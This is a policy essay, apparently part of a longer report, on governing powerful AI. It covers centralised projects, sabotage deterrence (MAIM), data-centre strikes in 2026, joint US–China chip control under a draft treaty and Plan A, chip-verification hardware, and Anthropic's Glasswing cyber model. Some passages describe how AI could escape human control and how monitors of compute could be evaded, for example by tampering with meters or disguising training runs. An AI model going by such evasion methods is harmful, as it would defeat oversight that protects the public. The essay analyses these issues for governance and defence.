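If several developers hold comparable models, a thief needs to steal from only one of them. If five projects each had an independent 10% yearly chance of losing such a model, the chance of at least one theft would be about 41%. A single project would be safer unless thieves were about four times as likely to succeed against it as against each of the five. It would have fewer systems to defend, more money and closer help from intelligence agencies. Davidson and Hadshar reply that it would also attract more determined thieves, perhaps before its defences were ready, and that the government could give several companies the same help.

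AI companies needed help with security in 2024. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. No AI company had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. Protection against states might require windowless rooms, a ban on personal phones and intrusive vetting of employees' finances and relationships. A company that did this alone could lose staff to its competitors. That is a reason to impose the same rules on every company, which does not require a merger.

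Even strict government secrecy can fail against another state. The physicist Klaus Fuchs worked on the Manhattan Project and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, consider it implausible that AI developers could keep out a superpower's spies. More than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and strict vetting would drive many of them abroad. A single project would therefore do more to keep dangerous models from criminals and terrorists than from China.

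### Who could restrain the project?

Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. Rival developers have the expertise and the motive to expose a company that gives its AI a secret loyalty. They also have to sell good systems to keep up with each other, which gives the public access to those systems. A single project would have no Western competitors to expose it or push it to sell good systems. It would probably also be closer to the president than any one of several companies would be, because a president would have to divide limited time among them.

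A charter could require the project to share its models and submit to checks. But Davidson and Hadshar point out that a government can abandon its own rules, whereas a company that stops competing loses business. They had seen no plan strong enough to stop a very powerful project from ignoring its overseers.

The board in Hastings-Woodhouse's design could block a model that might escape human control, but it would have no say over whether the president used a technically safe model against his opponents. She limits the board's authority to keep it from gaining too much power, and treats the wider problem of concentrated power as outside her subject. The president would probably nominate the board's members, subject to Senate approval.

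The Manhattan Project is a poor precedent for oversight. Its leaders kept part of its money in a secret account and hid the project from Congress, most of the cabinet and the vice president. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

If several companies held the strongest AI, someone who wanted to seize power would have to defeat or win over the other projects. This would not guarantee restraint, since a government could pressure all of the companies and any chief executive could try to make AI loyal to himself.

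Davidson and Hadshar tentatively conclude that centralisation would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They call the overall effect very unclear, and think a well-designed version of either arrangement would be better than a bad version of the other. They also reject the claim that a single project is inevitable. For example, if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two developers could split the market and both make a profit.

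### The best case for a single project

Someone can accept all of Forethought's concerns about power and still favour a single project if they think AI is likely to escape human control. Davidson and Hadshar put that risk below 10%. Suppose a single project would cut the risk of losing control by a fifth but add three percentage points to the risk of dictatorship. The cut would be worth two points if the risk of losing control starts at 10%, and ten points if it starts at 50%. Anyone who considers the two outcomes equally bad should oppose the project in the first case and support it in the second.

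A single project might cut the risk because one decision could stop the most dangerous work. If five companies each have to judge whether a model is safe to build, the least cautious may go ahead. The leaders of a single project could set a limit without worrying that a domestic competitor would ignore it. Approval from Congress would also give the project at least some authority to take risks with everyone's safety, which companies have little of.

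Even without a government-led project, the strongest AI could become so expensive to train that only one developer can afford it. Belfield estimated that by 2030 the largest training run might need 5 gigawatts of electricity and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. In that case, the public might be better off with a government-led project that had a charter and legal overseers than with a private monopoly. Davidson and Hadshar agree that if centralisation is coming, governments should start designing a good version early.

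This argument supports a project only if the project is prepared to stop. The commission proposed a race, which would concentrate power without much of the caution that could justify it.

Some arrangements would centralise only part of the work. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that one project could do the initial training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with companies, which would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several projects could continue, but each would need a central body's approval before training a much stronger model. Both options would give a central body a way to stop dangerous work and leave other organisations with the skill to check it. The second would leave more independent power outside the government.

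### Why rivals might attack it

Hendrycks and colleagues object to a single American project mainly because of how China would react. If the United States built a superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, and lost control of it, China's survival would be at risk. If the United States kept control, it could dominate China. They therefore expect China to disable such a project before it succeeds, and the United States to do the same to a Chinese one. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine that neither side will attack because both would be destroyed.

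They describe a series of increasingly serious actions. A state would begin by spying, then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. It would then openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and after that fire missiles at the data centre or its power stations. Finally, it would threaten targets unrelated to AI. They argue that nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. Putting one underground could take three to five times as long to build and raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

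They would deliberately leave data centres vulnerable, much as the 1972 missile treaty left American and Soviet cities exposed. They also want states to agree on what each step of the ladder means, allow inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary services, and build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would not endanger residents.

Remote sites would probably reduce deaths from a direct hit, but the people living nearby would face the danger from hosting a project that mainly serves others. Residents of Boston and Chicago made a similar complaint about Sentinel's missile bases. Distance also would not protect people elsewhere who share the site's electricity supply. A 5-gigawatt data centre would use about as much power as a city of a million people, and an attack on power stations that also supplied homes could cut off hospitals and water pumps far away.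 Separate power plants would reduce that risk. There is also pressure to build near cities. Belfield suggests that an international city nearby could help scientists work together, as Geneva does for the physics laboratory CERN.

### Data centres hit in 2026

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) could not establish whether Iran had aimed at the data centres. Fire-suppression systems then caused water damage, according to Mint's *Decoded*. Amazon's sites were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). By then some customers were known to have lost data permanently, according to Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes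 on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*. Most customers could continue by restoring backups or moving to other regions.

Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centres that autumn. Russian attacks cut or disrupted the internet for 100,000 households, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). One attack, on a district of Kyiv on 25 September, killed at least three people and injured seven. Two days later Russia hit a data centre in the city twice, injuring three people, two of them children, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes facility twice, injuring 3 including 2 children* (2026). On 19 October a ballistic missile destroyed a data centre belonging to the telecoms company Datagroup, which said it could not restore the site, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight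 Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026).

In October, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, disrupting email, payments and navigation, according to Mint. The sites housed three supercomputers with American Nvidia chips, which Russia cannot easily replace. CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) treated one October strike as an attempt to set back Russian AI. The motive is less certain in other cases. A Yandex site at Sasovo stands in the grounds of a machine-tool factory that supplies the arms industry, and The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* could not establish which was the target. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* left the same question open about a strike on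 Yandex's 63-megawatt site at Kaluga. But the maker of the drones, quoted in Interfax-Ukraine's *Fire Point* (2026), said Ukraine's forces had struck the data centre.

These attacks are good evidence that drones can disable large data centres, and that civilians get hurt when the sites are in cities. They are weak evidence for MAIM, because they came during ongoing wars and none of them stopped a project close to dominating AI. Amazon's customers recovered because Amazon could move them to other regions. A single project that put most of its chips in one place would lose that protection. A 5-gigawatt site would be about 80 times the size of the one at Kaluga.

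### Would the threat of sabotage deter anyone?

In 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison between mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence depends on being able to retaliate after an attack, but MAIM depends on a state attacking before its rival succeeds, which rewards acting early. A government that expects sabotage might hide its project, spread it across many sites or hurry to finish.

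Sabotage also delays a project more reliably than it ends one. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the covert methods they describe to Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and went on enriching. Israel and the United States bombed its main enrichment sites in June 2025, and by March 2026 they were at war with Iran again. Other disputes contributed to that war, but the earlier attacks did not produce a stable standoff. Unlike Iran, China and the United States have nuclear weapons, so either would take a much greater risk by firing missiles at the other's territory. A threat to do so is therefore less believable than a threat to hack.

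Another weakness of MAIM is that a state has to know when to act. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold called this the observability problem. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not a better algorithm, or whether the chips are being used to serve customers or to design the next model. A rival might miss the dangerous moment, or attack an ordinary commercial site by mistake. Stolen messages and insiders would help, but their information could be wrong or out of date.

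A single project would help with this problem by giving rivals fewer places to watch. The allied version would be even easier to observe, because its members would have to tell one another when a training run was starting and how much compute it would use. Belfield suggests sharing some of those records with adversaries, along with edited results of safety tests. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose AI inspectors that would keep a site's code secret and report only whether the site was breaking an agreed limit. They see sabotage as a way to hold rivals back while states negotiate such checks, and do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

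## What would joint government control of the world's AI chips mean for the public?

Two proposals describe in detail how rival governments could check on one another's AI projects. Both would have the United States and China track nearly all of the world's AI chips and would let either country destroy the other's chips if the other cheated. They differ most over whether companies could keep building stronger AI. This affects the public because governments that allow stronger AI have more reason to watch what people do with it.

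### A treaty to stop large training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete treaty, drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers knew how to control it, which might take decades. It sets its limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

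| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| New model, under 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model, over 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴, and people would still be able to use them. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because training methods improve. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a training run at the limit would produce a model as capable as one that needed 81 times as much compute at the start.

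The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, along with the design of better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish work the treaty's officials prohibit. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and governments could track where former AI researchers worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, so few people would face interviews, but the rule on publishing would limit what everyone could read. Medical AI, self-driving cars and other narrow uses could continue.

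### Moving the chips to inspected sites

Under the draft, anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them at a site that both governments could inspect. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Owners would still own their chips and could use them remotely, much as companies already use rented servers. Large data centres could stay where they are.

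The draft gives governments 120 days to find and move every group of chips above that size, but its appendix has a longer timeline. Scher and colleagues expect sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents to be monitored on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth, but they allow two years for the smallest. That delay matters less than it sounds because most AI chips are in a few large sites.

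Inspectors would work at the sites permanently, install tamper-proof cameras, measure electricity use and rerun some of the declared work to see whether it matched. If they could not tell what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

An Executive Council would run the system. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, though about four-fifths of the world's people live in neither country. Each could veto any decision, and the Council could amend the treaty without a vote by other members. A surprise inspection would also need the Council's consensus, so either power could block an inspection of its own suspicious site. Baruch had refused to give violators this kind of veto in 1946. Scher and colleagues try to make up for this by letting both countries spy on each other's chips, promising asylum to whistleblowers and allowing any member to act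 alone in an emergency.

### When one country could bomb another's data centre

A member that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, which the other would have to give within five days. The Council could then order more monitoring, make the offender give up chips or call for sanctions. If a member had credible evidence that anyone was building superintelligence, even in a country that never signed, it could hack the project, seize the chips or bomb the site. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised training run above the limits aims at superintelligence, so a government that trained a large model for its hospitals without permission could face the same response.

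Under the draft, such attacks must be proportionate and a last resort. The attacker must say publicly what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews each attack afterwards, but its decisions need consensus, so the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself, while smaller countries could not.

The people living near the targets would have little protection either. The attacker has to limit civilian harm only where that is practical and compatible with the mission. Scher and colleagues chose not to require data centres to be in remote places, partly because they expect attackers could shut one down without much damage around it. The Russian strikes on data centres in Kyiv in 2026, which injured children, suggest they are too hopeful.

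### Plan A

Daniel Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, in July 2026. It is a recommendation, whereas the team's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The scenario assumes that the American government makes good decisions throughout, while other governments pursue their own interests.

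Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, summarised it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The United States and China would order the few factories that make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that both countries could audit. Companies could still train stronger models, up to a ceiling that the two governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause development at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and spend roughly ten years using that AI to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

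Plan A would also spread the technology. Companies would have to publish their research methods, though they could no longer release new open-weight models. Plan A projects that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute. Every citizen would receive a share of the wealth, starting at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaching $1.6 million in 2035. Those sums depend on economic growth that no country has come close to, and Alexander calls this part of the scenario a "pleasant fantasy". Joint control of chips would make such payments possible but would not require governments to make them.

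Plan A argues against halting AI progress indefinitely because the deal would probably not last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. Plan A also cites the risk that inspectors would fail to find some chips.

### What the missing 1.5% could do

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate about 98.5% of existing chips. Researchers working from public information have located a smaller share, and Koopmanschap and Barten's guess leaves about 5% missing. Inspectors with legal powers and access to companies' sales records should do better, but 98.5% would be a very good result against a government that was hiding chips.

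Even a small share of chips left outside joint control could break the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour. In one version of Plan A's scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 would reach the limit in under three hours, so 500,000 would take about 33 minutes.

Plan A accepts that a secret project could train forbidden models, but treats an intelligence explosion as the greater danger. In an intelligence explosion, AI does the research that produces better AI, and progress speeds up sharply. This takes a great deal of compute, both to run the AI researchers and to run their experiments. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029 and uses about half of them for AI research. The secret project has about one two-hundredth as much as everyone else. The AI Futures Project calculates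 that the secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive military advantage.

That estimate depends heavily on how much the secret project can learn from others. Suppose the compute needed for a given result keeps falling threefold a year, and the project gets every improvement. In just under four years, a hidden 1.5% of the chips would be able to do what the entire stock could do at the start. If the improvement were only 1.5-fold a year, it would take a little over ten years. This is a crude measure, but it explains why Plan A relies mainly on adding chips and tries to slow the development of better methods, which spies can copy more easily than data centres.

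Publishing research works against joint control, because people working on a secret project could read it too. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, one critic predicted that if researchers could share ideas freely, they would probably find a way to build dangerous AI on modest hardware. One of the plan's authors replied that forbidding researchers to share ideas would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to a stricter version. Another participant pointed out that secrecy would not make the deal stable either. If American and Chinese officials watched each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of such a method and either could use it in secret.

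The plan predicts that the danger from hidden projects will shrink by 2040, because better lie detectors and inspection technology would reveal them. Neither exists yet in the form the plan requires.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A enforces the deal by making each country's AI depend on its rival. Under this arrangement, called mutually assured compute destruction, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, next to China. The chips there would stop working unless China kept sending them encrypted "continue" messages. China would put its own data centres in Canada on the same terms. If either country caught the other cheating, it would stop the messages and destroy the other's data centres. Scher and colleagues mentioned shared off-switches and sites in third countries, but left both out of their draft.

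The main criticism of this arrangement comes from Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, which compares Plan A to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. During the pause, the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. *Plan A* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The table shows how long an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take after this growth.

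| Year the deal collapses | Compute, compared with 2030 | Length of the intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | About 100 times | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | About 14 hours |

More companies and countries would also be able to start one, and they would all know the published methods the governments had banned. Whether the public would be worse off than without a deal depends on the risk it faces now. If an uncontrolled race would almost certainly kill everyone, making it faster changes little. If the risk is about 10% and a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, the deal could make a disaster much more likely.

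Compute destruction is meant to prevent this, but Forethought doubts that it would work. The other side would have to notice cheating within hours and destroy the data centres before the cheater copied its best models elsewhere. It would also have to be willing to do so, which Forethought considers the biggest problem. Nuclear deterrence works when nobody fires, but this deal would fail if the United States cheated and China did not respond. If China did respond, it would lose its own data centres too, and both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop each other from rebuilding quickly. By then, those could make up most of the physical economy. Ordinary people would lose jobs, services and income within days, to prevent a danger that their government might still be debating.

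Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI order the bombing without human approval once the stock of chips becomes very large. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then set off bombing that nobody could stop, wrecking two economies. People in Mongolia and Canada would also live beside targets in a dispute between other countries.

Forethought tentatively prefers to stop building chips and data centres and let AI improve slowly through better methods. If joint control then collapsed, the race that followed would be slower. But methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and Forethought thinks AI is easier to supervise when it improves through extra chips. It would still rely on better methods first, because governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy them. Despite these objections, it is sympathetic to Plan A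 as a concrete way to slow down.

### Who decides what is dangerous?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Plan A explains how governments would see each other's computing but not how they would settle disagreements about it. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after release, which American regulators consider dangerous and Chinese regulators do not. The American president phones Xi Jinping, and after shouting and threats, Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The essay questions why either country would let its rival cripple its economy without rules for resolving such disputes.

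Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to include, and that he would welcome a better design. He said that countries sharing information and being able to destroy each other's compute would be better than having no deal. The critic was not persuaded, arguing that radar can show that missiles are in the air, but only experts, who often disagree, could say whether an AI project had become dangerous. The critic added that a country that depended less on AI might destroy everyone's compute to gain an advantage, and that an unstable leader might do it for no good reason.

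The draft treaty has the procedures that Plan A lacks, including deadlines and a council. But each of the council's two members has a veto. If they disagreed about a serious threat, the treaty would leave each free to act on its own judgement, so the result would be much the same as under Plan A. A neutral third member could break ties, but neither country would readily let an outsider decide whether it could keep its chips.

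### Could governments read everyone's conversations?

The essay's most serious criticism for ordinary people concerns surveillance. Plan A would let governments tap the cables inside data centres and read the unencrypted data passing through them. Plan A predicts that most of the economy will run on AI by then, so that data would include business plans, political strategy and private questions. People could not avoid this surveillance by running a strong new model themselves, because the plan bans new open-weight models.

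Some AI services promise zero data retention, meaning they do not store what users type. According to the essay, Plan A would allow that promise on at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million could run under a weaker, probabilistic version, and 100 billion with no promise. If companies filled all three limits, about a millionth of the world's compute would carry the full promise and about a thousandth the weaker one. The plan sets severe penalties for cheating on chips but has no way to punish a government that breaks the promise.

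Kokotajlo answered that the alternatives would concentrate power more. He said that under Plan A more companies in more countries would have the strongest AI, and the public would know how they trained it, so governments and companies would find it harder to abuse. In his view, only a long halt to AI development, which he calls Plan S, might threaten privacy less. He added that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open-weight models, and with a much larger share of compute under zero data retention, which gives governments less reason to ask the public to accept the tight limits.

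Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, compared the chip rules to American rules on the sedative Xanax, which hardly anyone calls a dictatorship even though its makers and sellers have to register and accept inspections. A cutting-edge AI chip costs about $40,000, so the rules would not affect phones or laptops. By the plan's estimate, training one leading model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. If production of consumer devices roughly doubled, governments might tax them or require chips that cannot train AI.

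Alexander also pointed out that companies already read people's conversations. Months before a shooter killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI staff banned the shooter's account over posts about gun violence and debated whether to tell the police.

His argument is convincing about buying and owning chips, but much less so about what governments could see inside the data centres. A pharmacy database records who bought Xanax, not what they told their doctor. OpenAI decides what to report about its own customers. Plan A would give two governments technical access to nearly every AI company's customers at once, and one of those governments already uses the Golden Shield to police petitioners. Auditors from the other country might restrain some abuses, but each government would have more interest in watching its rival's weapons research than in protecting its rival's dissidents.

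### Would the governments keep the safeguards?

Another commenter on the LessWrong essay objected more generally that for any plan that controls AI and also limits its controllers, there is a similar plan without the limits, which the governments carrying it out would prefer. China has a reason to accept inspections of American data centres, but no obvious reason to insist that Americans have private conversations with AI.

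Kokotajlo accepted that the United States and China could start with Plan A and then drop the privacy promises, but said the same is true of every other proposal. Astral Codex Ten similarly conceded that a less idealistic government could ban open-weight models and never require companies to publish their methods.

The objection is strong because each country would be able and motivated to check the other for hidden chips, but would gain little by checking whether the other respected its citizens' privacy. Citizens would have to check that themselves, through courts, elections and the press, which are weak or absent in China. The plan's limits on power are therefore more likely to hold where they also serve the rival's interests. For example, each government wants to stop the other from secretly building a superintelligence that could dominate everyone.

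Scher and colleagues respond to the charge that their treaty is authoritarian by comparing it with what would happen without it. They argue that if a company built an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people could control the most powerful technology in history. The treaty would prevent anyone from having that power while governments worked out how to share it. This is a good argument for limiting the strongest AI, but it does not show that the people enforcing the limits would later give up their own powers. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and shared control, and leave the details to each country.

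### Checking chips without reading what people type

Inspectors can catch some violations without reading data. They can check a limit on training size by counting operations, and a limit on chip numbers by counting chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on a 2024 workshop to describe four ways of building such checks into chips and the equipment around them.

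| Mechanism | How it works | What the inspector learns |
|---|---|---|
| Verified reports | The chip measures its own work and signs the result with a secret key | How much computing it did, and perhaps whether it was training |
| Connection limits | Chips exchange data at high speed only with approved chips | How many chips can work together |
| Location checks | A server at a known place sends the chip a question and times the reply | Roughly where the chip is |
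| Licences | The chip stops after a set amount of work unless its owner gets a new licence | That the owner is still using it |

Location checks time a chip's reply to a signal. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within two milliseconds cannot be more than 300 kilometres away. A sealed part of the chip could also test a model for dangerous abilities and send the inspector a verified report of only the result, without revealing the model or its users' messages.

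These checks reveal far less than a tapped cable, but they may give the inspector as much power. A licence reveals almost nothing about what the owner is doing, yet whoever issues it can shut down any company, hospital or newspaper that depends on the chip. Plan A's "continue" messages work in much the same way. The public would need rules about who can refuse a licence as well as technology that protects its data.

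A chip owner determined to cheat could attack all of these mechanisms. They might tamper with the meter, add meaningless calculations to disguise training or spread the work across many data centres. They could also get round a connection limit by altering only a few chips, if those chips could pass data between groups that were supposed to be separate. Methods for training across distant sites are improving, and O'Gara and colleagues expect this to weaken connection limits more than the other mechanisms.

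Estimates vary of when the technology to monitor AI chips will be ready. Nvidia's H100 can already encrypt the data that a single chip exchanges with its server, but O'Gara and colleagues think that protecting many linked chips would probably need new hardware. They leave open how to make chips that a well-funded government could not tamper with. Scher and colleagues estimate that chips that could resist a state afraid of getting caught are two to five years away, and less secure versions only months away. They had seen little progress in the year after researchers first made that estimate. Astral Codex Ten estimates that Plan A's monitoring technology is one to two years away. The estimates may be compatible, since Plan A's technology would monitor data centres that auditors can also visit, which is easier than trusting a distant chip.

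Until then, the main protection for privacy may be a simple limit on the speed of connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than answering users' questions does. Inspectors could fit slow cables and check that nobody replaced them, without looking at the data.

This works only while the danger lies in training new models. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that using existing AI did not clearly pose a serious danger, and warned that checking would become harder and more intrusive if that changed. Astral Codex Ten reports that in 2026 the US government temporarily banned Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, for fear that people would use it for hacking and terrorism. Slow cables cannot help inspectors find hackers, so inspectors would have to examine what people ask AI to do. If AI becomes stronger before governments reach a deal, they will want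 to monitor more of how everyone uses it.

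## Should the strongest AI go first to a few trusted defenders or to everyone?

No international agreement settles who may use a powerful AI model, so the companies that build the models mostly decide. In spring 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find software flaws and build working attacks on them with little human help. The same skill is useful for repairing software. Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders first, rather than selling it to everyone or keeping it to itself.

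### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced this arrangement, called Project Glasswing, on 7 April. According to Fortune (2026), the partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic reasoned that other models would soon have the same abilities, perhaps in the hands of people who would misuse them, and that defenders should repair as much as they could before then.

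Starting with the makers of widely used software is efficient because one repair to Windows can protect every computer that installs it, whereas a short-range missile interceptor protects only the area around it. A hospital can therefore benefit from Microsoft's early access without using Mythos itself. At least five of the nine named companies (Amazon, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) were also investors in Anthropic or had agreed to invest. Their products are so widely used that anyone would probably have chosen them, but no outside body checked the choice.

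Few of the first partners ran essential services. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, which it said came from industries poorly represented in the first group, such as power, water, telecoms and health care, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which would probably rule out most small clinics and town halls. The volunteers who maintain open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, mostly received reports of flaws instead of the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos and $4 million for open-source security groups, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing*.

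Anthropic widened access again in October, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three levels. The lowest covers defensive work, and security teams, small security firms and open-source maintainers can apply for it. The middle level adds authorised test attacks. The highest, for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, is open only to organisations that Anthropic has reviewed together with the US government. A European grid operator therefore needs approval for this access from a foreign company working with a foreign government.

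OpenAI runs a similar programme, called Daybreak, for vetted security teams. When OpenAI announced its Astra model in September, it said the model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

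Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic found 5,500 more in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws were serious. Only 33 organisations supplied figures, and just over 9,300 patches (repairs to programs) had been released, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. That is roughly one patch for every 14 flaws, though one patch can repair several.

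Outsiders cannot check the partners' figures, but they can follow the open-source work more closely because Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count and a ledger of individual findings.

| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
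| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired in a published update | 629 |

The security firm VulnCheck counted fewer repairs. Its November review of the ledger found 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have published a repair, even if they never answered Anthropic. Even by that count, maintainers had repaired only about one reported flaw in eight. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity calculated that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since early September while the number marked fixed rose by 15. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has a commercial interest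 in the subject, but its figures come from Anthropic's ledger.

Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Some of those may be minor, so the comparison with 629 is rough. Even so, a controller can end up much better protected than the public without intending it, because Anthropic can order its own engineers to make repairs but can only send reports to volunteers and wait.

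Human attention limits how quickly possible flaws can be checked and fixed. Outside firms had checked only a sixth of them by November, so Anthropic sent 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without that check. Many maintainers were already struggling. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, describing a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using AI. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down to give them more time to design patches.

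The quality of the reports seems to vary by project. By VulnCheck's count, the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool built into billions of devices, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scanning service, saying they were not vulnerabilities. An engineer at the company behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Anthropic intends the service for teams that can already keep up with serious reports. This makes sense because more reports would not help an overwhelmed volunteer, but it leaves out the projects that most need help.

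From January 2027 these projects will also have less time, because Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to repair a serious flaw before it publishes the details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so keeping it quiet for three months no longer protects anyone. Anthropic will suggest a patch where it can and allow longer for systems that are hard to update. Where it does neither, users could be exposed if a volunteer misses the deadline, though they may already be exposed if attackers have found the flaw.

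A patch protects only the people who install it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had secretly used for spying. Two months later the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to disrupt at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England. The infected computers lacked the patch or ran outdated versions of Windows.

### A head start of about five months

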